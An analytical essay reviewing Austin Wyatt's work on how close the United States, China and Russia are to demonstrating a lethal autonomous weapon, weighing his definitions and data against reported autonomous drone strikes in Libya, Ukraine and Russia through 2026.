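# Austin Wyatt on how close the great powers are to demonstrating a lethal autonomous weapon

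## What is a demonstration point, and why did Wyatt look for one?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human deciding to fire. Scholars of military innovation use the term "demonstration point" for the moment when the first state shows the world a complete new means of fighting, after which other states have to respond. Austin Wyatt, an Australian security scholar, applied this concept to LAWS. He took his doctorate at Australian Catholic University, then held a research post with the University of New South Wales at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra, and later joined RAND Australia.

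In *Charting great power progress toward a lethal autonomous weapon system demonstration point* (*Defence Studies*, March 2020), Wyatt asked how close the great powers were to a demonstration point. He concluded that they had not reached it, but that the preparation for it, which he calls incubation, was already having geopolitical effects. The article compares the United States and China. His assessment of Russia comes from his doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Disruptive Impact of Lethal Autonomous Weapon System Diffusion* (2020). The thesis's third chapter sets out the theory, and its fifth treats the article's subject at greater length.

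Most research on military innovation looks back at finished cases such as the battleship. Wyatt wanted to study an innovation still under way, because he thought this one would leave governments little time to respond. Aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft cost so much that only major powers could copy them soon after their debut. Autonomous weapons draw on software, sensors and computing power that civilian firms already develop, so he expected small states and armed groups to follow quickly, though his claim that the barriers are low is disputable. A government that began to think about rules or countermeasures only after the demonstration would be late. He was also interested in rivalry between the great powers, because a rising state that masters a new way of fighting can get around its rival's lead in conventional forces without having to match it. The 2020 article presents LAWS as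 a comparatively cheap way to do so.

### Where autonomy begins

Whether a state has demonstrated a LAWS depends on what counts as one. Wyatt uses a definition from a 2018 paper he wrote with Jai Galliott, which requires that the weapon analyse its surroundings independently and make an active decision whether to fire, with no human supervising or guiding it. The definition applies to platforms, meaning the reusable vehicles, vessels, aircraft or gun mounts that deliver munitions, and not to the munitions themselves. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy are therefore hard to classify, because they search an area for targets on their own but are expendable. Landmines do not qualify, since they merely react to a stimulus.

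Autonomy comes in degrees, so Wyatt sorts weapons by how much of their "critical functions" (selecting, tracking and attacking targets) they perform alone. A semi-autonomous weapon works within limits that humans set beforehand. His example is the MDARS-E, an American guard robot that patrolled fenced sites and warned intruders to leave. If they stayed, it could fire pepper balls while it called for human guards. A supervised weapon, such as the Phalanx gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, selects and attacks targets itself, but a human can interrupt it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human after activation. Wyatt knew of no publicly acknowledged deployment of one, though he pointed to the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun from the South Korean firm DoDAAM, as a weapon with a fully autonomous mode. He opens the thesis by saying the gun has effectively independent control over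 engaging human targets, but later lists it as supervised. Both descriptions can be right, because the category depends on how the owner runs the gun as well as on what the gun can do.

In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, Wyatt showed that governments define autonomous weapons very differently. The American definition is the least demanding of the three he compared. Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The British Ministry of Defence's 2011 definition required a system that could understand "higher level intent and direction" and whose individual actions might be unpredictable. Wyatt thought this came close to requiring general AI, and doubted that any state would want a weapon it could not predict. China's 2018 position paper for the United Nations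 talks on these weapons sets five conditions: the weapon must carry a lethal payload, complete its whole task without human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill regardless of circumstances and targets, and learn from its environment in ways that exceed human expectations.

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode is a LAWS under the American definition because it selects and engages targets itself. It is not one under the British definition, because it cannot understand intent, or under the Chinese definition, because the crew can override it. A state that used the Chinese definition could field nearly everything now in development and still consistently deny that it had a LAWS. China endorsed a ban on the use of LAWS in April 2018, and Wyatt reads its narrow definition as an example of a state using terminology to gain influence over how the technology develops.

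### What makes an innovation spread

Wyatt took the idea of a demonstration point from *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the American political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz defines an innovation's demonstration point as the first time that "the potential of its full capabilities is reasonably known in the international system" through a first mover's actions (quoted in a *Book Review* of the volume). The book's adoption-capacity theory explains how fast and how far an innovation spreads, but not why one government wants it more than another does.

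The outcome depends on two requirements, financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity covers the price of each unit and whether the underlying technology comes from the commercial market, which lowers the cost, or only from military laboratories. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes organisational capital as the internal capacity to change recruiting, training or operations. Horowitz gauges it by how an armed force understands its main task, how much it invests in experiments, and how old the organisation is.

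Even a rich and skilled force can fail the second requirement. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships, and it first imagined the carrier as a base for aircraft that would spot for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, which changed naval warfare.

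Wyatt thought the theory gave too little weight to culture and domestic politics. He added the threats a country faces, the public's receptiveness to the weapon, and the armed forces' ability to work out or copy a method of using it. He kept Horowitz's list of five ways a state can respond after someone else demonstrates an innovation. The state can adopt the innovation, develop a counter to it, form a balancing alliance against the first mover, bandwagon with the first mover (as countries under the American nuclear umbrella do), or reassert its neutrality. States often try several of these at once or waver between them, but few had the resources to adopt battleships or carriers.

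### From foreshock to impact

Wyatt arranges these pieces into a life cycle with four phases. In the first, foreshock, a precursor technology makes its debut and becomes ordinary. In the second, innovation, somebody invents the new weapon and somebody, perhaps in another country, works out how to fight with it. He calls the invention the "hardware" and the doctrine and organisation the "software", so AI, confusingly, counts as hardware. The third phase, response, begins with the demonstration point and includes the reactions of other states. The last, impact, covers regional instability, further refinement of the weapon and possibly a new balance of power. An innovation that goes through all four phases is a revolution in military affairs, the usual term for a change large enough to alter how states fight and which of them hold power.

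The armed Predator drone is Wyatt's most recent case. Its foreshock seems to have been the use of earlier unmanned aircraft, such as the Israeli Scouts that helped to defeat Soviet-model air defences in Lebanon in 1982. General Atomics developed the Predator with a special weapons programme of the US Air Force, and in the 1990s the United States flew it over the Balkans only for surveillance. The decision to arm it came in June 2000. On 7 October 2001 a Predator carried out its first lethal strike with a Hellfire missile, which Wyatt treats as the demonstration point for armed drones. Others responded quickly. Within a few months, he reports, the authorities had detained a plotter who meant to fly a remote-controlled aircraft full of anthrax into the House of Commons. Within two years Hezbollah was flying surveillance drones supplied by Iran.

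Wyatt writes that drones spread to more than 80 states, but his thesis is inconsistent about what this figure counts. In some passages all of these states have combat drones, while in another the 80 include both states and non-state groups. In the chapter on drones, he writes that most of these states had only unarmed reconnaissance models. This version best fits his other counts: ten states had acquired armed drones from China by the end of 2017, and only five actors, including Hezbollah, had used armed drones in combat in the previous fifteen years. Armed drones, which the United States demonstrated in October 2001, therefore spread much more slowly than drones in general, which spread very quickly.

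Wyatt uses the tank to show why an invention is incomplete without a doctrine. Britain first used modern tanks in battle during the First World War. At the start of the Second, British and German tank-building technology was similar. The British had split their effort between infantry tanks, which suited the previous war, and fast, lightly armoured "cruisers" that were meant to operate in columns, rather like ships. The Germans instead combined tanks with radios, aircraft, logistics and other arms in one method of attack. Wyatt therefore dates the demonstration of armoured warfare to 1939, more than twenty years after the tank's first use.

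The incubation period is the time between the maturing of the hardware and the maturing of the software. It was almost zero for nuclear weapons, a few years for armed drones and two decades for tanks, so the earlier cases can't be used to predict a date for LAWS. Wyatt placed LAWS in the second phase, with immature technology and a doctrine that had only begun to form. The tank also shows a weakness in the method. An observer in 1917 could fairly have said that Britain had displayed a new weapon and that its enemies had to respond. Only the German campaigns showed how much had been missing. Demonstration points may be easy to recognise in retrospect but very hard to recognise at the time, which makes it difficult to judge how close the next one is.

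### One event, several answers

Wyatt's description of the demonstration point varies. In the thesis's theory chapter, a state reaches it when it "uses or displays" the innovation. In the chapter on LAWS, the first mover must have enough autonomy and operational integration to show that it could deploy such a weapon. *Toward a Trusted Autonomous Systems Offset Strategy* (Wyatt and Galliott 2021), a paper for the Australian Army, describes a first mover that deploys the innovation or acknowledges it publicly, a phrase that also appears in the thesis. The differences matter when one applies the wordings to particular events. Suppose a state has a working LAWS and does one of the following.

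| What the state does | "Uses or displays" | Shows that it could deploy | Deploys or publicly acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills with the weapon in secret and denies that it chose its own target | Reached | Not reached, since outsiders have learned nothing | Unclear: must the deployment be public too? |
| Runs a convincing exercise but calls the weapon "supervised" | Reached | Reached | Not reached |
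| Announces that a unit has the weapon and shows nothing | Not reached | Not reached | Reached |

Horowitz's original wording is the best guide here because it defines the demonstration point by what other governments know. The concept is meant to mark the moment when those governments have to respond, and they cannot respond to a strike they have not heard of or an announcement they do not believe. Under this reading, the secret strike becomes a demonstration only when it leaks.

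Such knowledge is unusually hard to get for autonomous weapons. Foreign officers could watch German tanks cross Poland, but they cannot see from outside whether a human approved a shot, and a gun like the Super aEgis II looks the same whether or not it needs human approval to fire. Wyatt and Galliott also note that armed forces have been unwilling to identify their systems as LAWS while international regulation is still under discussion. A public acknowledgement would be the easiest event to assign a date to, but it is also the one governments have most reason to avoid.

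### If AI is more like electricity

A more basic objection rests on a premise from Horowitz himself. In his 2018 article, he argued that AI is a general-purpose enabler, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile or a submarine. The same kind of technology can steer a vehicle, sort drone video or help a commander to plan. He wrote that AI might make several military innovations possible but was not one itself, and that no armed force had yet used it in a way that would qualify. Military AI, he judged, had not yet reached the stage of the first tanks in the First World War. He added that his own theory deals with major military innovations and needs adapting before it can apply to AI.

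Horowitz's point raises a difficulty for Wyatt, although Horowitz was not writing about him. Nobody can name the day on which a state demonstrated electricity. If armed forces adopt autonomy one function at a time, first for navigation, then for target recognition and eventually for the decision to fire, there may be no such day for autonomy either, only a long series of small upgrades.

One reply is that LAWS are much narrower than AI. Armoured warfare had a demonstration point even though the combustion engine it depended on did not. AI could likewise remain a general enabler while one use of it, a weapon that fires without a human decision, arrives on a particular date. This reply needs a fairly sharp line between LAWS and earlier weapons, which Wyatt's own view of autonomy as a spectrum blurs. In the thesis he cites Horowitz's comparison and responds by assessing movement, target identification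 and engagement separately. That is a sensible way to measure progress, but it leaves open how much progress, in which function, would amount to a demonstration.

Wyatt conceded more in his 2021 paper with Galliott. They accept that AI is an enabling invention, closer to the combustion engine than to the aircraft carrier, and conclude that it is too narrow to judge adoption solely by whether a military can send LAWS into direct combat. A middle power such as Australia can add limited autonomous functions to its platforms over the years and buy some systems ready-made. Yet they still describe a demonstration point that a first mover passes, after which other states choose a response, so their concession changes only the account of how followers adopt.

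The two positions are hard to reconcile. If followers can adopt autonomy piece by piece before anyone has demonstrated a complete weapon, some of them are already responding, and the third phase of Wyatt's cycle has begun without the demonstration that is supposed to start it. His finding in the 2020 article that incubation alone was having geopolitical effects also suggests this.

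## How ready did he find the technology and the doctrine, and has a demonstration happened since?

Wyatt judged that neither the technology nor the doctrine for LAWS was ready in 2020. He thought a state could already design a weapon with independent control over all its critical functions, but would have to accept a high rate of lethal error if it used one on a complex battlefield. He was therefore judging readiness by reliability, and he assumed that states would wait until their weapons were reliable enough.

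### Moving, identifying and engaging

Movement was the most mature function, because an armed robot navigates with much the same sensors as a self-driving car: satellite positioning, cameras, and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Software turns their data into a map and updates it as the vehicle moves. In the simplest method, "follow me", a vehicle trails an assigned leader and avoids obstacles. A small unit can bring heavy weapons or supplies along this way, but if the leader is killed or disabled, the vehicle usually cannot find a new one. Aircraft and boats more often travel between waypoints and adjust their route to avoid obstacles or threats, which even cheap hobby drones can do. This is much harder for ground vehicles because their surroundings are crowded and change quickly.

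Wyatt thought the main technical obstacle was identifying targets, and that scholars who concentrated on the decision to fire had misunderstood the problem. Image recognition could identify vehicles and buildings fairly well. It could also recognise a human, mostly by shape, but could not reliably tell which human, and facial recognition worked poorly outside the laboratory. Software might detect raised hands without being able to infer that the person was surrendering. Fighters could learn which behaviour marked them as targets and avoid it, or fake a surrender until the machine had moved on. Developers would also need a great deal of relevant training data, including data from classified target databases.

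He concluded that a ground weapon that chose its own targets would put civilians and friendly troops at high risk, citing as evidence that nearly all armed ground robots and sentry guns still had human oversight. But armed forces may also keep humans involved for legal or political reasons, which weakens this evidence. Wyatt reports that DoDAAM designed the Super aEgis II as fully autonomous and added a supervised mode only after a customer expressed concern.

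Firing at a target that a human had already designated was well within reach of existing technology. Wyatt illustrates this with a squad of US Marines fighting insurgents in a city with an armed ground robot called a MUTT, to which he adds the ability to engage targets itself. A sniper fires at them from several windows of an apartment building. From behind cover, a marine looks through the robot's cameras and designates the shooter as a legitimate target. The robot traces the incoming shots by sound and radar, follows the shooter from window to window and fires. It is unaffected by adrenaline and does not need to take cover. The squad's likely alternatives, an airstrike or heavy suppressive fire, would endanger more people.

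In this scenario the human decides that a particular person may be killed, and the robot does the rest. Wyatt calls it "a human-directed LAWS", which contradicts his own definition. The scenario also shows how hard it is to separate the functions. When the sniper leaves one window and a figure appears at another, someone has to establish whether this is the sniper or a resident. If the marine doesn't do it, the robot is identifying targets.

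### Fighting alongside humans or without them

Most of the doctrine armed forces had published by 2020 concerned human-machine teaming, which pairs autonomous systems with soldiers or commanders. A 2018 British concept note quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov on a 2005 tournament. He observed that weak players with a good method of using their computers did better than a strong computer alone, and better than strong players with a worse method.

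The least controversial uses were in logistics. Supply trucks could drive themselves along planned routes, as vehicles at Australian mines already did, and software could predict when aircraft needed repairs. In the Loyal Wingman programme, a pilot would lead uncrewed aircraft into combat. Wyatt says in one passage that the pilot designates the targets, but in another that the pilot only enables the use of lethal force just before the fight, after which the uncrewed aircraft take part independently. If the pilot's role ends there, the aircraft choose their own targets.

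Wyatt considered AI in headquarters one of the most promising forms of human-machine teaming, and found the United States, China, Australia and Britain all pursuing it. A military headquarters is a large, static target, partly because it needs so many people to filter information for the commander. A virtual assistant, which he nicknamed Lieutenant Siri, would analyse incoming intelligence and put the most important items first so the commander could decide faster.

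Teaming requires soldiers to trust machines that may fail suddenly or need human help too late for anyone to give it. Wyatt's example is the Oerlikon GDF-005, an anti-aircraft gun that killed nine people in a friendly-fire accident in 2007. Teaming also gives up some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, so planners had begun to consider weapons that fight alone. One proposal was to put robot pilots in outdated fighters, which might win by numbers. Swarms of cheap aircraft could attack airfields or troops by following general rules. In a war with a country such as China, weapons might have to operate where the enemy had cut their communications. A lethal autonomous weapon could also enter territory too dangerous for a special forces team and kill a specific person. It would identify the target by face, other biometric data and phone signal, though Wyatt had found facial recognition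 unreliable.

He compared this stage with armoured warfare between the world wars. He also took the shared interest in teaming and swarms as a sign that the developers were influencing each other, although similar technology could have led them to the same ideas independently.

Wyatt expected fully autonomous weapons eventually to outperform supervised ones while being less expensive and less politically damaging, and thought it would be folly to assume that armed forces would always keep a human involved. An aircraft that has to wait for a signal, and then for a person to react, will lose to one that does not. This argument about speed is convincing for air combat and cyberwarfare, where tiny delays can be decisive, but less so for an attack on a parked truck or a building, where a few seconds usually make little difference.

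Wyatt's evidence on timing is thin. In the theory chapter, he reports a wide expert consensus that autonomous weapons would be mature enough for limited use on land within two decades, or by about 2040. He begins the chapter on LAWS by saying that a demonstration point is not imminent, and ends it with a US Joint Forces Command study that estimated one could arrive by 2025. The study is no longer public, and Wyatt cites it only through a 2009 article by Armin Krishnan. Events in the mid-2020s came close to the estimate, but it is not good evidence, because it was at least eleven years old when he used it and readers cannot check the study's definition of an autonomous weapon or its method.

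### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first serious candidate for a demonstration dates from March 2020, the month Wyatt's article appeared, when forces of Libya's UN-backed government routed troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported to the Security Council, in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

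The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can fly it by hand or let machine vision steer it, according to an analysis of the panel's report that the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in its casebook entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel did not specify which mode the operators used. Because it wrote "or", any given attack could have come from either a Kargu-2 or an ordinary drone. Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but the panel did not attribute any particular death to an autonomous weapon. The matter takes up a few lines of a 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

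The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was less cautious. In its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, it presented the report as proof that armed forces had used autonomous weapons. It quoted the panel but replaced the words about ordinary drones with an ellipsis, which removed the main source of doubt. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quotes Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, who wrote that such an attack would open "a new chapter in autonomous weapons", but the published evidence does not show that one took place.

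### From terminal guidance to target selection in Ukraine

The evidence from Ukraine is much better. Both sides began by automating the last stretch of an attack, with software that locks on to a target selected by a remote pilot and steers the drone into it. Russia's V2U drone does this with a small commercial computer, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, and a new version of the Shahed-136 has a similar system that works without satellite navigation, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*. Wyatt had already found this kind of terminal guidance feasible, and it leaves the choice of target to a human.

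In early 2025, people in the Ukrainian armed forces were still telling the analyst Kateryna Bondar that they were far from "real killer robots", she told Nover in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. That September, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relayed accounts from the *Wall Street Journal* of three Ukrainian drones that flew to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike among themselves, which is a smaller step than choosing a target.

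Ukraine may already have gone further than this in secret. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed a test from around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters switched to a "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched an area that humans had chosen, and attacked targets they selected themselves. Piloted drones then inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The account comes from Kokhanovskyy alone, who gave it at an event the Ukrainian embassy hosted. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Gerald Mako noted in Small Wars Journal (*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026), and its official position is that it fields no weapon that selects and engages targets without a human.

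The nearest thing to an official admission concerns a different weapon. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelensky had just dismissed as defence minister, told the *New York Times* that Ukraine had used strikes on occupied Crimea to test a drone that picks its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The drone was not yet in mass production. Fedorov would have known about the tests, but he no longer spoke for the government. Ukrainian statements also differ on how much autonomy is the goal. At an earlier defence technology event, Fedorov's ministry had promised a "fully automated frontline" (Resilience Media, *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*). In April 2026 Tsvok told AP (2026), in an interview about Ukraine's battlefield AI, that the aim was efficiency and not "100% autonomy".

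The best-documented case is Russian. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged drone, flew towards a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, where it selected its exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to Ukrainian experts and officials cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). It flew in a group of about six drones, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas. The computer from the fatal strike was unencrypted, so they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code listing the kinds of target it would attack.

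Some caution is needed because, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, not of the one that killed the three civilians. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules in those two were Jetson Orins, but the interpretation of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side, and Meduza reports no Russian acknowledgement. Still, the physical evidence is hard to explain if a pilot was in control, and Ukrainian officials described repeated Russian tests in the city since May. Bondar, who had relayed the scepticism of early 2025, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians.

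These cases largely support Wyatt's view of what the machines could not do. At Chasiv Yar the Ukrainians avoided having to identify targets by picking an area where, in Kokhanovskyy's words, "we know everything will be dead". The drone in Zaporizhzhia looked for propane tanks, and Wyatt had written that software could recognise objects more easily than it could recognise people. Neither weapon had to distinguish a soldier from a civilian or notice a surrender. He was wrong about how states would behave, since they did not wait for weapons that could make such distinctions. The operators themselves had sent the Zaporizhzhia drone to a civilian gas station, so the civilian deaths there are not an example of the misidentification he feared.

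The tempo of combat also mattered less than Wyatt expected. Drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets, and Fedorov argues for robots mainly because they keep soldiers alive. A drone without a radio link needs no pilot near the front and gives the enemy no signal to jam. Of the concepts Wyatt described, strikes where communications fail come closest to what happened.

### Has anyone passed the demonstration point?

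In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the United States followed the other branch of Wyatt's doctrine, using AI in the headquarters. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (*Newsweek*, 2026) reported that Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Mako explains in *Small Wars Journal* that in American concepts of operation, AI may detect, identify or rank targets, but a human makes the final decision to attack. Maven is therefore not a LAWS, even if it speeds up killing.

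It is unclear how much that final decision matters at this pace. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets at once. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Wyatt had warned that human control means little if supervisors accept a machine's identification of a target at face value.

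The drones in Ukraine are harder to classify. Under the Pentagon's definition, the one in Zaporizhzhia was autonomous because it selected its target after launch without further human intervention. It only partly fits Wyatt's description of a semi-autonomous weapon. Like the weapons he describes, it looked for a designated category of target within geographic limits, in this case propane tanks at one gas station. But he also calls such weapons "human in the loop", and nobody could have intervened in the flight of a drone without an antenna. He reserves the term LAWS for platforms that deliver munitions, which excludes these drones because they destroy themselves on impact. That exclusion seems artificial, since the choice of target is the same whether or not the aircraft survives.

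If one sets it aside, the result depends on which of Wyatt's wordings of the demonstration point one applies.

| Case | "Uses or displays" | Shows that it could deploy | Deploys or publicly acknowledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Only if the drones chose their own targets, which is unproven | No | No proven deployment; the maker denies the capability |
| Ukrainian test, mid-2024 | Yes, if Kokhanovskyy is right | No: a single test, secret for two years | No official confirmation |
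| Ukrainian strikes in Crimea | Yes, according to Fedorov | In part: still at the testing stage | Almost: a minister spoke, but after his dismissal |
| Russian strikes in Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes, on the Ukrainian evidence | Probably: repeated attacks and captured wreckage | Yes, if tests on real targets count as deployment |

Some writers regard the matter as settled. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) counts both the 2024 test and the Zaporizhzhia strike as autonomous killings. That is probably right, given the evidence for Zaporizhzhia. States can also display such a weapon without killing anyone. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose and hit a target with the help of a map a human had drawn.

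In Horowitz's sense, an innovation has been demonstrated only when other governments have a reasonable idea of its full capabilities, so a killing alone is not enough. By late 2026 they had good reason to believe that Russia and Ukraine had both tested weapons that select their own targets. They knew much less about how often these weapons fail, and neither country had shown an established way of fighting with them. Ukraine had not mass-produced its drone, and it is unclear why Russia tested its drone on gas stations and recruitment centres. The closest parallel in the history Wyatt recounts is the British tank of the First World War, which was in use but still lacked a mature doctrine.

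## How did the United States, China and Russia compare?

Wyatt compared the capacity of the United States and China to develop LAWS on five measures: funding, research base, civilian participation, talent and training data. He concluded that China still lagged in significant areas, but that it was no longer safe to assume the United States would have the advantage once such weapons appeared. He assessed Russia much more briefly, in a part of the thesis that also covers Britain, Israel and South Korea. His main evidence on the United States and China follows, with money in US dollars.

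| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $9.6 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems in the 2019 defence budget | Over $7 billion for AI from the cities of Xiangtan and Tianjin; an innovation fund in Beijing expected to reach $14.86 billion |
| Research base | $2 billion for the AI programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 2.5% of GDP promised for research and development; almost twice as many relevant patents |
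| Civilian participation | Google withdrew from Project Maven | Baidu and Alibaba Cloud work in state laboratories |
| Talent | A deep pool of experts, some of them campaigning against military uses | Four times as many science and engineering undergraduates, but less access to the best researchers |
| Training data | A lead based on internet services such as Gmail | Almost 30% of the world's data by 2030, on one projection |

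### Money and laboratories

The American budget figures are large, but they cover different things. The $9.6 billion for 2019 comes from a trade association for makers of unmanned vehicles and covers unmanned systems in general. For 2020, Wyatt gives a request of $3.7 billion for research on autonomous systems. The drop of more than 60% probably reflects differences in which programmes the sources include, rather than a cut in Pentagon spending.

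Wyatt writes in his thesis that the Pentagon requested $927 billion for AI in 2020, which is plainly a slip because it exceeds the Pentagon's entire budget. The Department of Defense gives the figure as $927 million. The total also depends on what counts as AI. A keyword search of the same request, in Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, found $1.6 billion of AI research in the armed services alone. Adding "autonomy" and "autonomous" to the search raised the total for the whole department to more than $7.9 billion.

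Two more of Wyatt's American figures come from *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Pentagon spent $149 million on autonomy research in 2015 and earmarked $18 billion for the next five years. The $18 billion probably covers much more than the $149 million, which was only for research in a few priority areas, such as machine perception and cooperation between humans and machines. If both figures counted the same thing, annual spending would have risen 24-fold. Wyatt also writes that DARPA receives 29% of military research funding, but SIPRI gives 29% as DARPA's share of the funding for autonomy.

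Wyatt had no military research budget to cite for China, and SIPRI could not find one for China or Russia either. He therefore used substitutes, such as total defence spending, which roughly tripled between 2007 and 2017, and the AI funds that Chinese cities had announced. The funds are good evidence that Chinese officials wanted to lead in AI, but poor evidence about weapons, because they cover AI in general and a city can announce a fund without ever providing all the money. Wyatt thought a weakening economy might undermine China's whole effort.

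In Wyatt's account of American research, DARPA worked on long-term projects, while the armed services' laboratories and a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which received $1.7 billion to get started, looked for results that soldiers could use soon. The Defense Innovation Unit, an office in Silicon Valley, brought in start-ups. Russia and China set up similar offices and also copied DARPA's prize competitions.

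China had built the world's fastest supercomputer in 2016, and its National University of Defence Technology had recently opened two centres for unmanned systems and AI. Wyatt rejected the view that China could only copy or steal technology, and cited its lead in patents. But when SIPRI ranked universities by their publications on AI and robotics, American ones dominated every topic. SIPRI warned that the number of publications does not reflect their quality or influence, and the same is true of patent counts.

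### Companies, people and data

Wyatt thought the countries differed most in how willing civilians were to help the military. Google pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its staff objected. Few prominent American universities accepted military money for research on AI and unmanned platforms, so most of the relevant work had civilian aims. Wyatt thought China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which companies and universities share their research with the armed forces, was notably more successful, partly because Xi Jinping was personally committed to it. Tsinghua University, for example, had set up two military laboratories with the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

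In Wyatt's account, the Chinese government's control over technology firms is both a strength and a weakness. It can make firms cooperate, but it also discourages them from risky experiments. Wyatt believed that such experiments produce revolutionary advances, while tight control produces only gradual ones. This is plausible, but he offered no way to weigh the gain in cooperation against the loss in originality, and the comparison depends heavily on that balance.

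The United States and China both had trouble recruiting the best people. The Pentagon planned to train its own staff in AI and borrow civilian experts, but some of the most prominent American researchers belonged to groups that opposed military uses of autonomy. China produced many more graduates and tried to make up for its shortage of top researchers by cooperating with foreign universities. Chinese nationals also made up 25% of science and engineering graduates of American universities, which Wyatt counts as an advantage for China. It is an advantage only if they go home, since those who stay are part of the American talent pool.

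The measure of training data is the weakest because, as Wyatt points out, the data have to suit the task. If a robotic patrol boat is to fire only on an enemy's ships, its developers need sensor data from those ships, and synthetic data can only partly replace them. A country's share of the world's data consists largely of messages, videos, purchases and the like, which would not help the boat. The projected 30% therefore matters much less for Chinese weapons than for Chinese AI in general. An army at war gathers relevant data every day, but none of the five measures includes this.

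All five describe what a country puts into its programme. Kania, whose earlier work supplied much of Wyatt's evidence on China, looked at the weapons themselves in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020) and was more cautious. She concluded that nobody could assess with high confidence whether, when or in what numbers China had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. She found no direct evidence that it had formally fielded an "AI weapon", which a Chinese military dictionary defined in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

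The evidence Kania did find was ambiguous. China's armed forces had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy, and had modified aircraft similarly, perhaps to overwhelm Taiwan's air defences. The American defence secretary said in 2019 that Chinese firms were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous, including when carrying out strikes. But advertising a capability does not demonstrate it, and an observer cannot tell from a drone's appearance whether somebody is steering it. Kania also listed bottlenecks that Wyatt's five measures miss or understate, above all China's dependence on foreign suppliers for specialised AI chips.

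Her findings do not contradict his conclusion, since he claimed only that an American lead was uncertain, but they make it hard to claim anything stronger. The public evidence was consistent with China being close behind the United States in 2020, years behind, or ahead in some kinds of weapon.

### Russia

The thesis describes Russia as a state with large ambitions and a capable arms industry, about which little information is public. The Foundation for Advanced Studies (known by its Russian initials, FPI) is Russia's counterpart to DARPA. It relies even more than the American and Chinese agencies on long partnerships with other institutes. One of its laboratories, with staff from fifteen Russian universities and a Japanese one, was developing new optical sensors. In 2018 the FPI held a contest in Vladivostok for remote-controlled and autonomous boats, which drew 26 universities. Where Russian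 industry fell short, the government bought from abroad, including drones from Israel.

Wyatt overstates Russia's spending on military robotics. Citing SIPRI, he writes that Russia had committed about $346 billion to it for 2016 to 2025, but in SIPRI's report that sum is the budget of Russia's whole rearmament programme, in which robotics was one priority. The sum is implausibly large for robotics alone, since over ten years it would have been about half of Russia's entire military spending at the time, and many times what the United States had earmarked for autonomy. SIPRI took the figure from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, and noted that Russia had not disclosed detailed spending on its main robotics initiatives.

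The thesis also gives the FPI an annual budget of $78 million, but the footnote cites an unrelated news story about a Chinese warship seizing an American drone. According to SIPRI, $78 million was the FPI's total budget for 2015–16, and a significant part of it went to robotics. With the figures corrected, Russia goes from the biggest spender of the three to probably the smallest.

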